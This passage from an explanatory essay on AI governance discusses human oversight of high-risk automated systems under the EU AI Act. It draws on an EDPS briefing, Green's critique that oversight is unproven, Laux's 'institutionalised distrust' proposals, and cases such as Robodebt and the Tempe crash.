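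Operators are still accountable for their mistakes when responsibility is shared more fairly. A developer who approves a change to every customer's discount without opening it has done something wrong. But if she had 60 requests that hour and a target to meet, her replacement will be in the same position. EDPS recommends that investigators ask both why the operator missed an alert and why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage.

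### The case for mandated oversight

The law can require employers to provide what operators can't obtain for themselves. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support, which the Polish advisers and the Robodebt staff largely lacked. Without such a duty, employers that give operators enough time to review have higher costs than competitors that don't.

Real-time oversight also lets a person intervene before a decision takes effect, which later audits can't do. The EDPS considers it the most consequential form of oversight for this reason. An audit might find months later that a system wrongly rejected a job applicant, when someone else already has the job. The Tempe crash itself gives some support to human oversight, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented it or made it less severe when the software did not.

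These arguments support keeping the requirement for human oversight and also requiring proof that it works. They don't refute Green, who objects to relying on oversight that nobody has shown to work. The AI Act already says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and the delayed standards could specify how providers and deployers should test this. All of Green's objections would still apply to a rule that only required a named person with a stop button.

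EDPS's 2025 briefing comes close to this position. It treats human oversight as one of several safeguards rather than a substitute for an accurate system, and recommends regular external audits of operators' working conditions as well as the technology. It also presents Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that people and organisations will sometimes fail or serve their own interests. Under his proposal, an organisation would have to:

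- justify in a detailed report why it uses the system;
- rotate overseers and involve several people in decisions;
- keep each overseer's powers narrow;
- let affected people challenge decisions in court;
- disclose how oversight works and publish the results of tests.

The briefing is not a legal interpretation, and much of it collects other people's proposals. Of these, publishing test results would answer Green most directly. An employer that ranks job applicants with AI could report how many planted errors its recruiters caught, how long they had for each application and how often they overruled the system. A rejected applicant or a court could then judge whether the recruiter was in a position to notice a mistake.
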